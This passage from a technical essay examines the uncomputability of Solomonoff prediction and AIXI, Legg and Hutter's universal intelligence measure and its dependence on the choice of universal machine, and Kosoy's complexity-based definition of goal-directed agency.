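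1. M learns the sequence 1111…, so after enough 1s it gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. Run the approximations for every number of 1s in parallel until one of them passes 1/2, say the one for t₀ ones. (They must run in parallel because any single one might stay below 1/2 forever.)
2. Write down t₀ ones and then a 0.
3. M also learns the sequence that continues with 1s forever after this 0. Search in the same way for a number t₁ of further 1s after which the prediction of another 1 passes 1/2, write them down, and add a second 0.
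4. Continue in this way forever.

The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s. Before each 0, M assigns a probability above 1/2 to a 1, so its loss at each 0 is more than one bit and its total loss is infinite. This is a contradiction, because M's total loss on any computable sequence is finite.

This argument is close to Putnam's original one. Rather than full computability of the predictor, Putnam's second requirement was that for any true computable pattern, one can compute a number of confirming observations after which the predicted probability of the next one exceeds 1/2. Sterkenburg notes that if M's predictions were lower semicomputable, they would meet this requirement, which Putnam had already shown to be incompatible with learning every computable pattern.

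Leike and Hutter use a different sequence, in which every second bit repeats the bit before, but M's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to one. (The sequence is uncomputable; otherwise this probability would converge to one.) Their argument uses a hypothesis that matches M's predictions for the odd-numbered bits and predicts with certainty that each even-numbered bit repeats the one before. If M's predictions were lower semicomputable, this hypothesis would be too, and M would have to dominate it. The product of M's probabilities for the repeated bits would then stay above some positive number. But infinitely many of these probabilities lie below a fixed value less than one, so the product tends to zero, and M's predictions cannot be lower semicomputable.

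M's predictions are still limit-computable, because both totals converge and M(x) is never zero, so their quotient converges to the right value. But at any moment, an estimate of 0.8 for the next bit is compatible with any true value.

### Levels of uncomputability

The arithmetical hierarchy classifies questions by the unlimited searches they involve. The answer to "Does program p halt?" is yes if there is a step at which p halts, so a finite search can confirm a yes. Questions of this form make up the level Σ₁, and their negations, such as "Is p still running at every step?", make up Π₁. "Does p print forever?" is harder, because the answer is yes only if for every n there is a step at which p has printed n bits. It belongs to Π₂, which contains the questions of the form "for every … there is …". Questions of the form "there is … such that for every …" belong to Σ₂. Each further alternation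 between "there is" and "for every" leads to a higher level. A question is in Δₙ if it has both a Σₙ and a Πₙ form. Δ₁ corresponds to the computable functions and Δ₂ to the limit-computable ones.

Leike and Hutter classify a prior by the question "is this probability greater than q?", where q is any fraction.

| Prior | Probability of a string | Prediction after a string |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ₁: lower semicomputable, not computable | Δ₂: limit-computable, neither lower nor upper semicomputable |
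| M, normalised at every step | Δ₂: limit-computable, neither lower nor upper semicomputable | Δ₂: the same |
| M without the programs whose output is finite | Π₂: not limit-computable | Δ₃: not limit-computable |

Normalising M, or rescaling its predictions to add up to one, yields a true measure that still dominates every hypothesis in the mixture. Its predictions stay at the same level of computability, but a program can no longer approximate the probabilities of strings from below.

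Another way to remove the leak is to delete every program that prints only finitely many bits. This raises the level of uncomputability, because it requires deciding which programs print forever. To prove this, Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that runs a particular program for each number n. The program prints a marker string and then runs an endless series of searches, printing another 0 each time one succeeds, so it prints forever only if every search succeeds. If it does print forever, the marker's probability exceeds that of its mirror image, the same string with 0s and 1s swapped, by exactly 2^(−n−2). Otherwise the two probabilities are equal. Limit-computing these probabilities would therefore answer questions that are not limit-computable. The proof covers only machines of this design, but Leike and Hutter expect the result to hold for every universal machine.

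An agent such as AIXI must also compare the expected rewards of its actions, which can raise the level further.

### The same argument with an oracle

Putnam showed that no computable predictor does as well as every other computable predictor. The same is true of limit-computable predictors. The reason can be explained with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that a program can use to determine whether any given program halts.

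Hutter proves that a function is limit-computable if and only if a program with a halting oracle can compute it to any requested accuracy. Given guesses that converge, the program asks the oracle whether the guesses ever change by more than the requested accuracy after step 1, then after step 2, and so on until the answer is no. The oracle can answer because a search for such a change halts only if it finds one. Conversely, a program without an oracle can run the same calculation as a program with one by treating whatever has not halted within t steps as never halting, and repeating the calculation for larger and larger t. The calculation with the oracle consults it only finitely many times, so from some t onwards all the substituted answers it uses are correct and the result is within the requested accuracy.

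Putnam's construction still works with the oracle. For every limit-computable predictor, there is a limit-computable sequence on which it loses at least about one bit at every step. A stronger oracle, which also decides whether programs that use the first oracle halt, allows more predictors but also more sequences. Sterkenburg concludes from the two diagonal arguments that no level of the hierarchy contains a predictor that is optimal among all predictors at that level.

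M is optimal within a different class, the predictors that one obtains from lower semicomputable semimeasures by division. Sterkenburg doubts that this is a natural description of the possible methods of prediction. Anyone who used such a predictor would have to stop the approximation at some point and announce a number. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's sequence defeats it. If no program can decide, then being able to approximate the predictions does not bring them within reach. (Different computable approximations need not even converge to one another, as Neth's *Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023) emphasizes.)

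### Is the semicomputable class worth having?

These results lead to Sterkenburg's objection to Levin's version of the prior. If the predictor does not have to be computable, the plain mixture of computable measures already learns every computable measure, and it has no missing probability to explain.

The best available reply comes from Hutter, who grants that it is not important for prediction whether a mixture belongs to its own class. He cares that the class is large, so that it is more likely to contain the truth, and that the mixture is computable in at least some weak sense. He compares seven classes of measures and semimeasures, from the exactly computable to the limit-computable, and asks which of them a limit-computable prior can dominate. The largest of the seven that it can dominate is the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures. No limit-computable semimeasure dominates all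 the limit-computable measures.

Sterkenburg also asks why, since the normalised version of M is only limit-computable, we shouldn't mix all the limit-computable measures instead. That mixture would dominate every one of them, so by Hutter's theorem it could not be limit-computable, and no ordinary program could produce approximations that converge to it.

Hutter's reply is a weaker argument against the plain mixture of computable measures, because that mixture can be limit-computable too. With a halting oracle, a program can list all the computable measures whose probabilities are fractions. It goes through every program and checks the probabilities that each one outputs for strings of one bit, two bits and so on. If a value never appears or the values do not add up, it keeps the valid part and continues with fair coin tosses. The result is still a computable measure, so the list contains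 only computable measures. The program then mixes the listed measures with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This mixture is limit-computable because a program with a halting oracle computes it. Probabilities that are not fractions require more bookkeeping but no stronger oracle.

The predictions of both mixtures can therefore be at the same level, Δ₂. M covers more hypotheses, since it includes everything a program can generate from coin tosses, even data that may stop. But Hutter notes that there is no largest class that a limit-computable prior can dominate, and that Jürgen Schmidhuber has found a natural class that is larger than Levin's and also contains its own mixture. M has another advantage, because a program can approximate its probability for a string from below. This is impossible for the plain mixture because it is a true measure. The approximation is useful for finding the probability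 of a whole string, but prediction requires dividing two such probabilities, and the result can't generally be approximated from below. Sterkenburg's objection therefore still applies to predicting data from a computable source.

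## Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

After surveying the definitions that psychologists and other experts have given, Legg and Hutter settled on one of their own: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their measure Υ expresses the same idea as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of the policy π in the environment μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of μ.

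### The choices behind the formula

An agent needs a way to learn what its goal is. A goal can be explained in words to a person but not to a dog, and a definition of intelligence for all agents has to cover those that don't understand language. Legg and Hutter therefore have the environment give the agent rewards, as animal trainers do with food.

One objection to considering only computable environments is that the physical universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that only the probabilities of events need to be computable, not the events themselves, and that no known law of physics violates this requirement. Quantum computers may be faster than ordinary ones, but a Turing machine with enough time could compute anything they can. If physicists discovered an uncomputable process, one could base a new measure on a stronger model of computation.

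Formally, K(μ) is the complexity of μ's index in a list of environments. No program can list exactly the computable environments, so the definition has to use the longer list of lower semicomputable environments and sum over only the computable ones.

Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, and define V(π, μ) as the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … without discounting. If they discounted rewards by a factor γ, every score would depend on γ, and they want a definition without a parameter to set. For any such factor, there is also a task that requires looking further ahead: five moves are enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Critics have pointed out that the universe doesn't limit rewards in this way. Legg and Hutter answer that a reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of what happens in the world. In a more accurate model,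 a separate goal system would make this interpretation, and the limit would apply to that system.

The weights 2^(−K(μ)) come from Occam's razor. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, yet the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. The correct answer on the test is the one given by the simpler hypothesis, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simpler hypotheses.

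Legg and Hutter considered weighting environments by difficulty instead of complexity, but rejected the idea. A problem is difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. An environment with an intricate structure that always gives the maximum reward is complex but easy, because doing nothing is optimal. However, the agent does not know this in advance. It has to use Occam's razor to judge which environment it is in, so the weights depend on the environment's complexity.

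The right judgement may still lead to a bad result. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn, and a player who answers yes receives the note. By the 13th note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but the questioner will shoot a player who says yes to that one. A player who has noticed nothing may say no and survive. Υ averages over environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Environments in which yes always earns the note are simpler than this one, so the sensible player scores higher overall.

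### Two agents in three environments

Consider three environments with two buttons each. They run for ten cycles, and every correct press earns 0.1.

- In the constant environment, right is always correct.
- In the alternating environment, a press is correct if it differs from the one before, and the first press earns nothing.
- In the code environment, the correct presses are right, right, left, left, left, right, right, left, left, right. The first mistake ends all payment.

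One agent, the learner, presses left first, repeats any press that earned a reward, and otherwise switches. The other, the specialist, always enters the code. Suppose the three environments have complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alternating | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
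| Code | 8 | 1/256 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.128 | 0.079 |

The specialist's perfect result in the code environment adds only 0.004 to its score. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It would score below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue would miss trivial patterns in the simplest environments. Legg and Hutter do not know how a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and they think some learning algorithms might do comparatively well.

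### AIXI has the highest score

The expected reward in a mixture of environments is the weighted sum of the expected rewards in each of them. Υ(π) is therefore the expected reward of π under the Solomonoff prior ξ. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines Υ this way, except that it includes all lower semicomputable environments and uses a discount. AIXI maximises expected reward under ξ, so it has the highest possible Υ by construction. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses Υ as its reference scale for general intelligence, with AIXI as the endpoint.

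In each cycle AIXI updates the weight of every environment according to how well it predicted the history so far. It then works out, for each action, the expected total reward if all later actions are the best available, and takes the action with the highest value. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no program can do this, whichever universal machine defines ξ. The proof is a diagonal argument like Putnam's:

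1. Suppose that a program computes AIXI's actions. Define an environment μ that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what this program would do. Once the agent does anything else, the reward is 1 forever.
2. μ is computable, because it only has to run the program and compare actions. It therefore has some positive weight w in ξ.
3. In μ, AIXI earns 0 forever. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so its expected future reward tends to 0 and eventually falls below w.
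4. μ has predicted every reward with certainty, so its weight has not fallen below w. Any other action would earn the full reward in μ and is therefore worth at least w. AIXI would have to take it, which contradicts the definition of μ.

Computable policies can nevertheless come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. With a discount, rewards after some cycle k add little to the score, so a table of AIXI's actions for the first k cycles scores nearly as high as AIXI. The table is finite, so some program contains it, although nobody has a general method for finding its entries. If two percepts are possible in each cycle, a table for 20 cycles has about a million entries.

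Leike and Hutter also place AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy, where Δ₁ is the computable level and Δ₂ the limit-computable one. AIXI's level depends on how one defines expected reward and on whether one accepts an action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best.

| Agent | Optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | at most Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI with a discount, original formula | at most Δ₄ | at most Δ₃ |
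| AIXI with a discount, all rewards counted | at most Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| Same planner, told the true computable environment | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |

Exact optimality is harder because two actions may have equal values. If the values differ, good enough approximations will eventually separate them, but no finite accuracy is enough to confirm that they are equal. Accepting any action whose value is within ε of the best avoids this problem.

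The original formula for AIXI with an infinite horizon counts rewards only in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment stops, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. The formula ranks the second action higher. On some universal machines, even an agent within ε of optimal under this formula is not limit-computable. Leike and Hutter's alternative counts every reward received, which removes both problems. They think any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit-computable, because otherwise no program could approximate it and it could not guide practical research. AIXI meets this standard if it counts all rewards and only has to be within ε of optimal.

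### No charge for time or memory

Υ sets no limit on time or memory in any of the four places where a definition could have one. An environment with a 20-bit program has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ even if the program runs for a billion years before each reward. The agent may be uncomputable, as AIXI is. The formula contains no rival policies to restrict, and no evaluator can finish the calculation. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) contrasts this lack of limits with AIXItl, Hutter's bounded agent, which limits both program length and computing time per cycle.

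Legg and Hutter do not restrict how an agent works internally because they care only about what it can do. The philosopher Ned Block objected to behavioural tests of intelligence because a machine could pass the Turing test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and so seem intelligent without being so. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine could score highly on Υ. If it succeeds in a huge range of environments, they do not mind whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They reply similarly to John Searle, who argued that a system could give all the right answers without understanding anything. They argue that if understanding affects performance in some environment, Υ already measures it, and if it doesn't, it makes no practical difference.

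Legg and Hutter quote several researchers, including Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who put limited resources into the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter call this "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible agent has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If some new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the extremely capable machines built with it were intelligent. People also don't usually judge intelligence relative to resources. A rat with human abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Legg and Hutter treat getting the most intelligence per unit of computation as a separate and important goal. They also note that Υ does reward efficient use of data, since an agent that learns quickly has more time to collect rewards.

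This argument works for comparing real agents, whose resources are already limited. It doesn't justify ignoring running time when weighting environments, and Legg and Hutter are more flexible on that point. They say that people would not usually call a very short program simple if it takes an enormous time to run, and they suggest that a practical test replace K with a measure that includes running time.

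### Uncomputability as a by-product of breadth

Legg and Hutter respond to the uncomputability of K by arguing that a definition need not be a test. They also warn about definitions that anyone can check. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passes them all. Defining intelligence by a fixed set of tasks would have the same weakness. They argue that it is better to define the concept as cleanly as possible and then improve the tests.

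According to this reply, uncomputability is a drawback worth accepting. Examining a computable version of the formula is one way to check whether uncomputability is only a drawback.

Replacing K with something computable does not make the mixture computable, because Putnam's argument works for any positive weights, as does the proof that AIXI is uncomputable. A computable mixture has to leave some environments out, for example by using a list of those that respond within a fixed time. With such a list, computable weights and a computable discount, a program can calculate the score of any computable policy to any requested accuracy. Leike and Hutter's results for known environments imply that a program can also find a policy within ε of the best.

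The result still defines intelligence as success in many environments. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies the energy efficiency of intelligent systems, goes further and replaces Υ with a weighted sum of performance over a finite set of tasks, with chosen weights and each performance between 0 and 1. This sum keeps the form of the definition, so the uncomputability does come from the breadth of environments covered.

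The computable versions are not universal. The nearly best policy on a restricted list is computable, so the environment that gives reward 0 for doing what this policy does and 1 for anything else is computable too. The list must omit that environment or give it very little weight. Somebody also has to choose the tasks. Legg and Hutter criticise an earlier proposal by W. D. Smith for relying on researchers to invent tests and add them to a common pool. They wanted weights that follow from the theory of computation and not from anyone's opinion of what matters. Υ depends on the choice of universal machine, so they may not have achieved this.

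### Why the choice of machine can reorder agents

By the invariance theorem, changing the universal machine changes K by at most some constant c, so the weight of each environment changes by a factor between 2^(−c) and 2^c. Because this factor can differ between environments, agents' scores need not all change in proportion, and their ranking can change.

A different machine could run the code environment on the input 0 and, on any input that begins with 1, pass the rest to the original machine. With this machine, the complexity of the code environment falls from 8 bits to 1, and the complexities of the other two environments rise by one bit each, to 4 and 6. The specialist now scores 0.54 and the learner 0.064, which reverses their order, although no complexity has changed by more than seven bits.

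A difference of seven bits hardly matters for prediction, because it changes the total log loss by at most seven bits on a sequence of any length. But Υ is a single number between 0 and 1 that depends on the weights assigned before the agent observes anything. Seven bits in a weight is a factor of 128, which covers most of that range.

The choice of machine can reverse the order of almost any two policies. Suppose two deterministic policies take the same actions up to some history and then choose differently. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses as the first policy does, and 0 forever otherwise. The first policy scores higher under a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, and the second scores higher if that weight goes instead to an environment that rewards the second policy's choice.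 Both environments are computable even if the policies are not, because a program for either needs to contain only the history and one action.

Leike and Hutter use such environments to prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. One of the earliest results in favour of AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, but a policy that does nothing is also Pareto optimal.

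They also show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of prior. In one environment, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, or to "hell", where it is always 0. Mixing this environment with ξ in proportions of 0.999 to 0.001 gives another Solomonoff prior, under which every deterministic policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. If AIXI, built with the original ξ, starts with the action that leads to hell, it is among the least intelligent policies under the new prior. Conversely, for any computable policy and any ε > 0, there is a universal machine on which the policy scores within ε of the maximum.

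With a fixed lifetime of m cycles, one machine even gives all policies the same score. It reads m random bits from its program and uses them to swap or keep each of the agent's first m actions before the environment receives them. The environment therefore receives random actions whatever the agent does.

### Dogmatic priors

A different machine also changes what AIXI does. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that can keep AIXI on any computable policy π, for example "always press left". Their construction uses an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. After any other action, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior is

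ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, ν keeps 99 per cent of the weight. Pressing the right button leads to hell in ν, so even if it leads to the maximum reward in ξ, its expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. AIXI will therefore press left as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from doing so, and it will never discover whether the right button in fact gives a reward of 1 every time.

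They estimate that running an ordinary program on the dogmatic machine takes only about seven extra bits when ε is 0.01. The dogmatic prior would therefore predict a sequence almost as well as the original prior. It gives the agent wrong predictions only about actions the agent never tries.

In a task that rewards correct predictions, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI predict only every third bit correctly, which is worse than random guessing. An AIXI that considers only the next reward is immune to this because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect it. Leike and Hutter give one other notable exception, a Bayesian agent that considers only environments where it can recover from every mistake and that looks further and further ahead. Such an agent will eventually act optimally.

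As Meulemans and colleagues recount, researchers had conjectured that AIXI would converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment, but bad priors show that in general it does not. This also weakens one of Legg and Hutter's arguments for Υ, in which they cited theorems about AIXI as evidence that agents with a very high score are extremely powerful and general. Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or depends on the machine, and that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence".

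### Replies to machine dependence

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They suggested allowing only simple machines, with few internal states and symbols. They expected the choice among such machines to make little difference for highly capable agents, and they found the ranking of their simple example agents fairly insensitive to it. The later results do not refute this expectation, since the machines in the proofs are artificial, but nobody has proved it.

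Other researchers have looked for a criterion that would single out natural machines. Markus Müller considered the probability that one universal machine simulates another and looked for a distribution over machines that this process leaves unchanged, but no such distribution exists. One could instead require that a machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, one then has to choose the reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) argues that if some class of machines is especially suitable for induction, it must not be possible to obtain arbitrary weights from machines within that class. This condition does not identify such a class.

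A third response is to accept only conclusions that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as standard practice in algorithmic information theory and adopts it for its own theory of observations. This requirement rules out nearly every ranking by Υ, because for any two deterministic policies that differ while rewards still count, some universal machines rank the first higher and others the second. The computability results still hold, since on every universal machine AIXI is uncomputable and computable policies come arbitrarily close to its score.

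One can also repair the agent. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards before it knows much, so it relies on its prior and may never correct it. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds deliberate exploration to AIXI. For any choice of machine and any computable environment, the average gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable tends to zero. But it must sometimes explore even when it knows that doing so is very likely to be dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. The guarantee also compares the agent only with what is still achievable, so an agent that falls into a trap where every action is equally bad still satisfies it. Exploration does not fix the measure, because BayesExp's score on Υ still depends on the machine.

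### The objection to Occam's razor

Agreement on a machine would still leave open why simple environments should count for more. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to define intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague and expect that people, and perhaps superintelligent machines, would interpret it differently. They also know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and point out that science finds simple things, such as particles and molecules, alongside complex ones, such as galaxies and mammals. They note that arguments for simplicity in machine learning concern the computation required and how well predictions generalise, and do not assume that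 the truth is simple.

They also criticise the economist Milton Friedman for recommending simplicity as a way to choose one hypothesis when several fit the evidence, without explaining why scientists should choose only one. That criticism does not apply to Υ, which keeps every environment in the sum. Kolmogorov complexity only partly answers the charge of vagueness. It is exact once a universal machine is fixed, but choosing the machine raises the same disagreement about what is simple.

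Legg and Hutter can answer part of the remaining objection. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Whatever the weights, all but a finite number of environments must share an arbitrarily small part of the total. Only finitely many environments lie below any given complexity, so very complex ones must get little weight. But this does not imply that a 10-bit environment should count 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one, or even that it should count for more. To justify such weights, Legg and Hutter rely on the judgement that intelligent people prefer simple hypotheses.

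Dominitz and Manski propose using decision theory instead. A decision maker lists the possible states of the world, first discards every dominated action, and then chooses among the rest. An action is dominated if some alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. They see reasonable ways to choose among the remaining actions, but no uniquely best way. If the states are all the computable environments and the actions are policies, the first step discards nothing, because every policy is Pareto optimal. Any comparison between agents then depends on the weights or other rule chosen for the second step. A rule that judges each policy by its worst case cannot distinguish between policies here, because one of the environments always gives a reward of 0, whatever the policy.

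## Defining a goal-directed agent without limits on computation

Legg and Hutter's measure takes the agent's goal as given, because the rewards come from the environment. Someone studying an unfamiliar system has no such reward to observe. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, lists this reliance on a given goal as one of the measure's two main limitations, along with its dependence on the universal machine. She wants a theory for identifying which systems are agents, and what kind of agents they are, without assuming a goal in advance. It would apply to people, whose values nobody has written down, and to agents that nobody designed, such as those that evolved.

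She asks whether behaviour alone is enough to identify a goal-directed agent. The observer knows the complete policy π, including its responses to histories that will never occur, but not the mechanism that produces it. If one noughts-and-crosses program searches through all continuations and another looks up its moves in a table, they count as one policy as long as they would always make the same move. K(π) is the length of the shortest program with that behaviour, whichever program the machine runs.

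### Every policy is optimal for something

Every policy π is optimal for some prior ζ and some utility function U, so this condition does not distinguish goal-directed policies from others. Let U assign 1 to each cycle as long as all the agent's actions so far are the ones that π prescribes, and 0 to every cycle from the first deviation onwards. Then π gets the maximum utility in every environment, so it is optimal under every prior.

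U must give no further reward after the first action that differs from π. Suppose instead that U gave a reward of 1 for every action that matches π, and that the interaction ended after 5 cycles for an agent that always follows π but after 100 cycles for one that makes a mistake. An agent could then receive 99 instead of 5 by making one deliberate mistake.

A contrived prior can also make a policy π optimal. If ζ assigns probability 1 to environments where any departure from π leads to zero reward forever, then π is optimal for an agent whose only goal is reward. This is Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior taken to its limit. The simplest method is to use a constant utility function, which makes every policy optimal, including random ones.

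Kosoy reports that Armstrong and Mindermann used constructions like these to argue that behaviour alone can hardly ever justify ascribing a utility function. The natural reply is that such goals are too contrived to count. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares a noughts-and-crosses player that searches for the best move with one that follows a lookup table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching player still plays optimally, but the table player loses to almost anyone. One could say that the table player is trying to follow its table, but that is a strange and complicated goal, so "maybe it doesn't count". A definition based on this reply needs a measure of how complicated a goal is.

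### Requiring a simple goal and a simple prior

Kolmogorov complexity is the obvious candidate, but changing the universal machine can shift its value by a constant, so a limit such as "at most 100 bits" has no fixed meaning. Kosoy therefore considers requiring K(π) to be much larger than K(U) + K(ζ), a difference that could grow without bound. The behaviour then has a long direct description and a much shorter one as the pursuit of a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the second kind of description the intentional stance.

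If programs can compute U and ζ, no policy satisfies the condition. The phrase "the optimal policy for U and ζ" fully describes π in K(U) + K(ζ) + O(1) bits, where O(1) is a constant that does not depend on U or ζ. Suppose that the goal takes 50 bits, the prior 200, and a general planner 300. The planner is a program that accepts any goal and prior, searches through all courses of action and outputs the best. The three together form a program for π, so K(π) is at most 550 and exceeds K(U) + K(ζ) by at most 300.

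A richer goal does not help. With a goal of 5,000 bits and a prior of 20,000, the excess is still at most 300, because the planner is the same. The figure of 300 isn't a fact about the policy either, since a universal machine with a built-in planner would reduce it to a few bits. (Strictly, a program cannot always recognise an exact tie between two actions, so the planner may have to accept a policy within a tiny margin of the best.)

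Measured by Kolmogorov complexity (K), perfect chess play is barely more complex than the rules of chess. The rules fit into a short program, and adding a brute-force search that finds perfect play takes perhaps a few hundred more bits. The search would run for longer than the age of the universe, but K depends only on the program's length, not its running time.

Kosoy first concluded that a definition has to penalize computation as well as program length. The 550-bit program then no longer counts as simple, and an optimal policy can be far more complex than its goal and prior because finding the best actions takes a lot of computation. Her definition penalized the use of time and memory. She later corrected this, noting that the definition also makes sense without these penalties because the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, even though it consists of computable hypotheses. With such a prior,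 the 200 bits in the example become infinite, so the sum 50 + 200 + 300 no longer limits the program's length.

### The unbounded definition

In Kosoy's definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′,

if E_ζ^π′[U] ≥ E_ζ^π[U], then K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

Here E_ζ^π[U] is the expected utility of π under ζ, and ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior over environments, which Hutter writes as ξ. Every policy π′ that does at least as well as π must be at least g bits longer than the goal and the prior together, where the divergence D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) is used as the complexity of the prior.

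If U takes 50 bits, the divergence is 5 bits, and the shortest rival is 9,000 bits long, then π has a g of at least 8,945.

Comparing π with its rivals, and not just measuring π, keeps a policy from scoring well merely because it is complex. Suppose a policy presses buttons in an irregular order and takes 10,000 bits to describe. If the goal is to see as many green lights as possible and the presses have no particular bearing on that, some short program will see at least as many, so the policy has a low g for this goal. Kosoy compares the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "optimization power", which measures how small a share of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the actual one. In her version, with U and ζ fixed, the outcomes are policies, and each policy's share depends on its complexity.

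Since π is itself one of the policies it is compared with, g can never exceed K(π). K(π) is finite for any computable policy, so only an uncomputable policy can have g = +∞. Kosoy calls a policy "perfectly goal-directed" if, for some U and ζ, no computable policy does as well. Such a policy must be optimal for that U and ζ. Finite tables of actions are computable and come arbitrarily close to the best expected utility, as they do for AIXI, so some table would do better than any policy that wasn't optimal.

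### What the divergence charges for

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(P‖Q) is the expected extra log loss from predicting with Q instead of P when P generates the data. Suppose P is a fair coin. If Q gives heads a probability of 3/4, the divergence is about 0.21 bits per toss. If Q is certain of heads, the divergence is infinite, because Q gives tails a probability of zero and tails can occur. If we swap the roles, so that P is a two-headed coin and Q is a fair coin, the divergence is only 1 bit per toss.

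To apply this to environments, Kosoy writes ζ₀ and ζ as mixtures of the same component environments with different weights, then takes the divergence between the two sets of weights. This divergence depends on the choice of components, so Kosoy uses the smallest value that any choice allows. Let e be a deterministic environment with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in ζ₀.

| Prior ζ | D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) | D_KL(ζ‖ζ₀) |
|---|---|---|
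| ζ₀ itself | 0 | 0 |
| e alone | infinite | at most 100 bits |
| ¼ζ₀ + ¾e | at most 2 bits | at most 75 bits |

Her definition uses D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ), which is infinite whenever ζ gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under ζ₀. She says that this keeps ζ from being dogmatic, but a prior can be very confident without ruling anything out, and its divergence can still be small. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, for example, has a divergence of at most about 6.7 bits.

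Kosoy argues that encoding the policy in the utility function or the prior gains nothing, because it would leave no difference in complexity. This is right for the utility function, since K(U) counts in full, but it seems to be wrong for the prior, because the divergence in this direction doesn't count the length of anything that ζ adds to ζ₀. The following counterexample is derived from her formula but is not her own.

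Let s be a random string of 10,000 bits, and let π type s whatever it observes. An environment ν shows a 0 in every cycle, except that the 10,000th observation is a 1 if the agent has typed s. Let U be 1 if the 10,000th observation is a 1, and 0 otherwise, and let ζ be ¼ζ₀ + ¾ν. The expected utility of π is at least 3/4. A rival that types s with probability p when it sees only 0s can expect at most 1/4 + 3p/4, so to match this, p must be at least 2/3. One can then recover s from the rival's program by feeding it 0s and noting the more likely action each time, so the program must have close to 10,000 bits. If U takes 50 bits and the recovery procedure another 50, π has a g of nearly 9,900, although all it does is type one meaningless string, because the formula has no penalty for building s into the prior.

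Kosoy's 2023 version of the measure penalizes the description length of the universal machine that defines the prior. A machine that gave ν most of the weight would have to contain s, so the trick would gain nothing. It also doesn't affect the case ζ = ζ₀, where the prior adds nothing and the divergence is zero.

### Why the short description is no longer a program

Kosoy's one-sentence reason is that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, although its hypotheses are computable. The derivation below fills in the steps and is not quoted from her.

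Start with any computable sequence z of observations. One of the environments in ζ₀ shows z whatever the agent does, so ζ₀ gives z a probability of at least some w₀ > 0, however long the sequence runs. Suppose D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) is a finite number d. Now sort everything that might happen into two outcomes, "z forever" and "anything else". Merging outcomes can't increase a divergence, so if w is the probability that ζ gives to "z forever",

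w₀ log₂(w₀/w) + (1 − w₀) log₂((1 − w₀)/(1 − w)) ≤ d.

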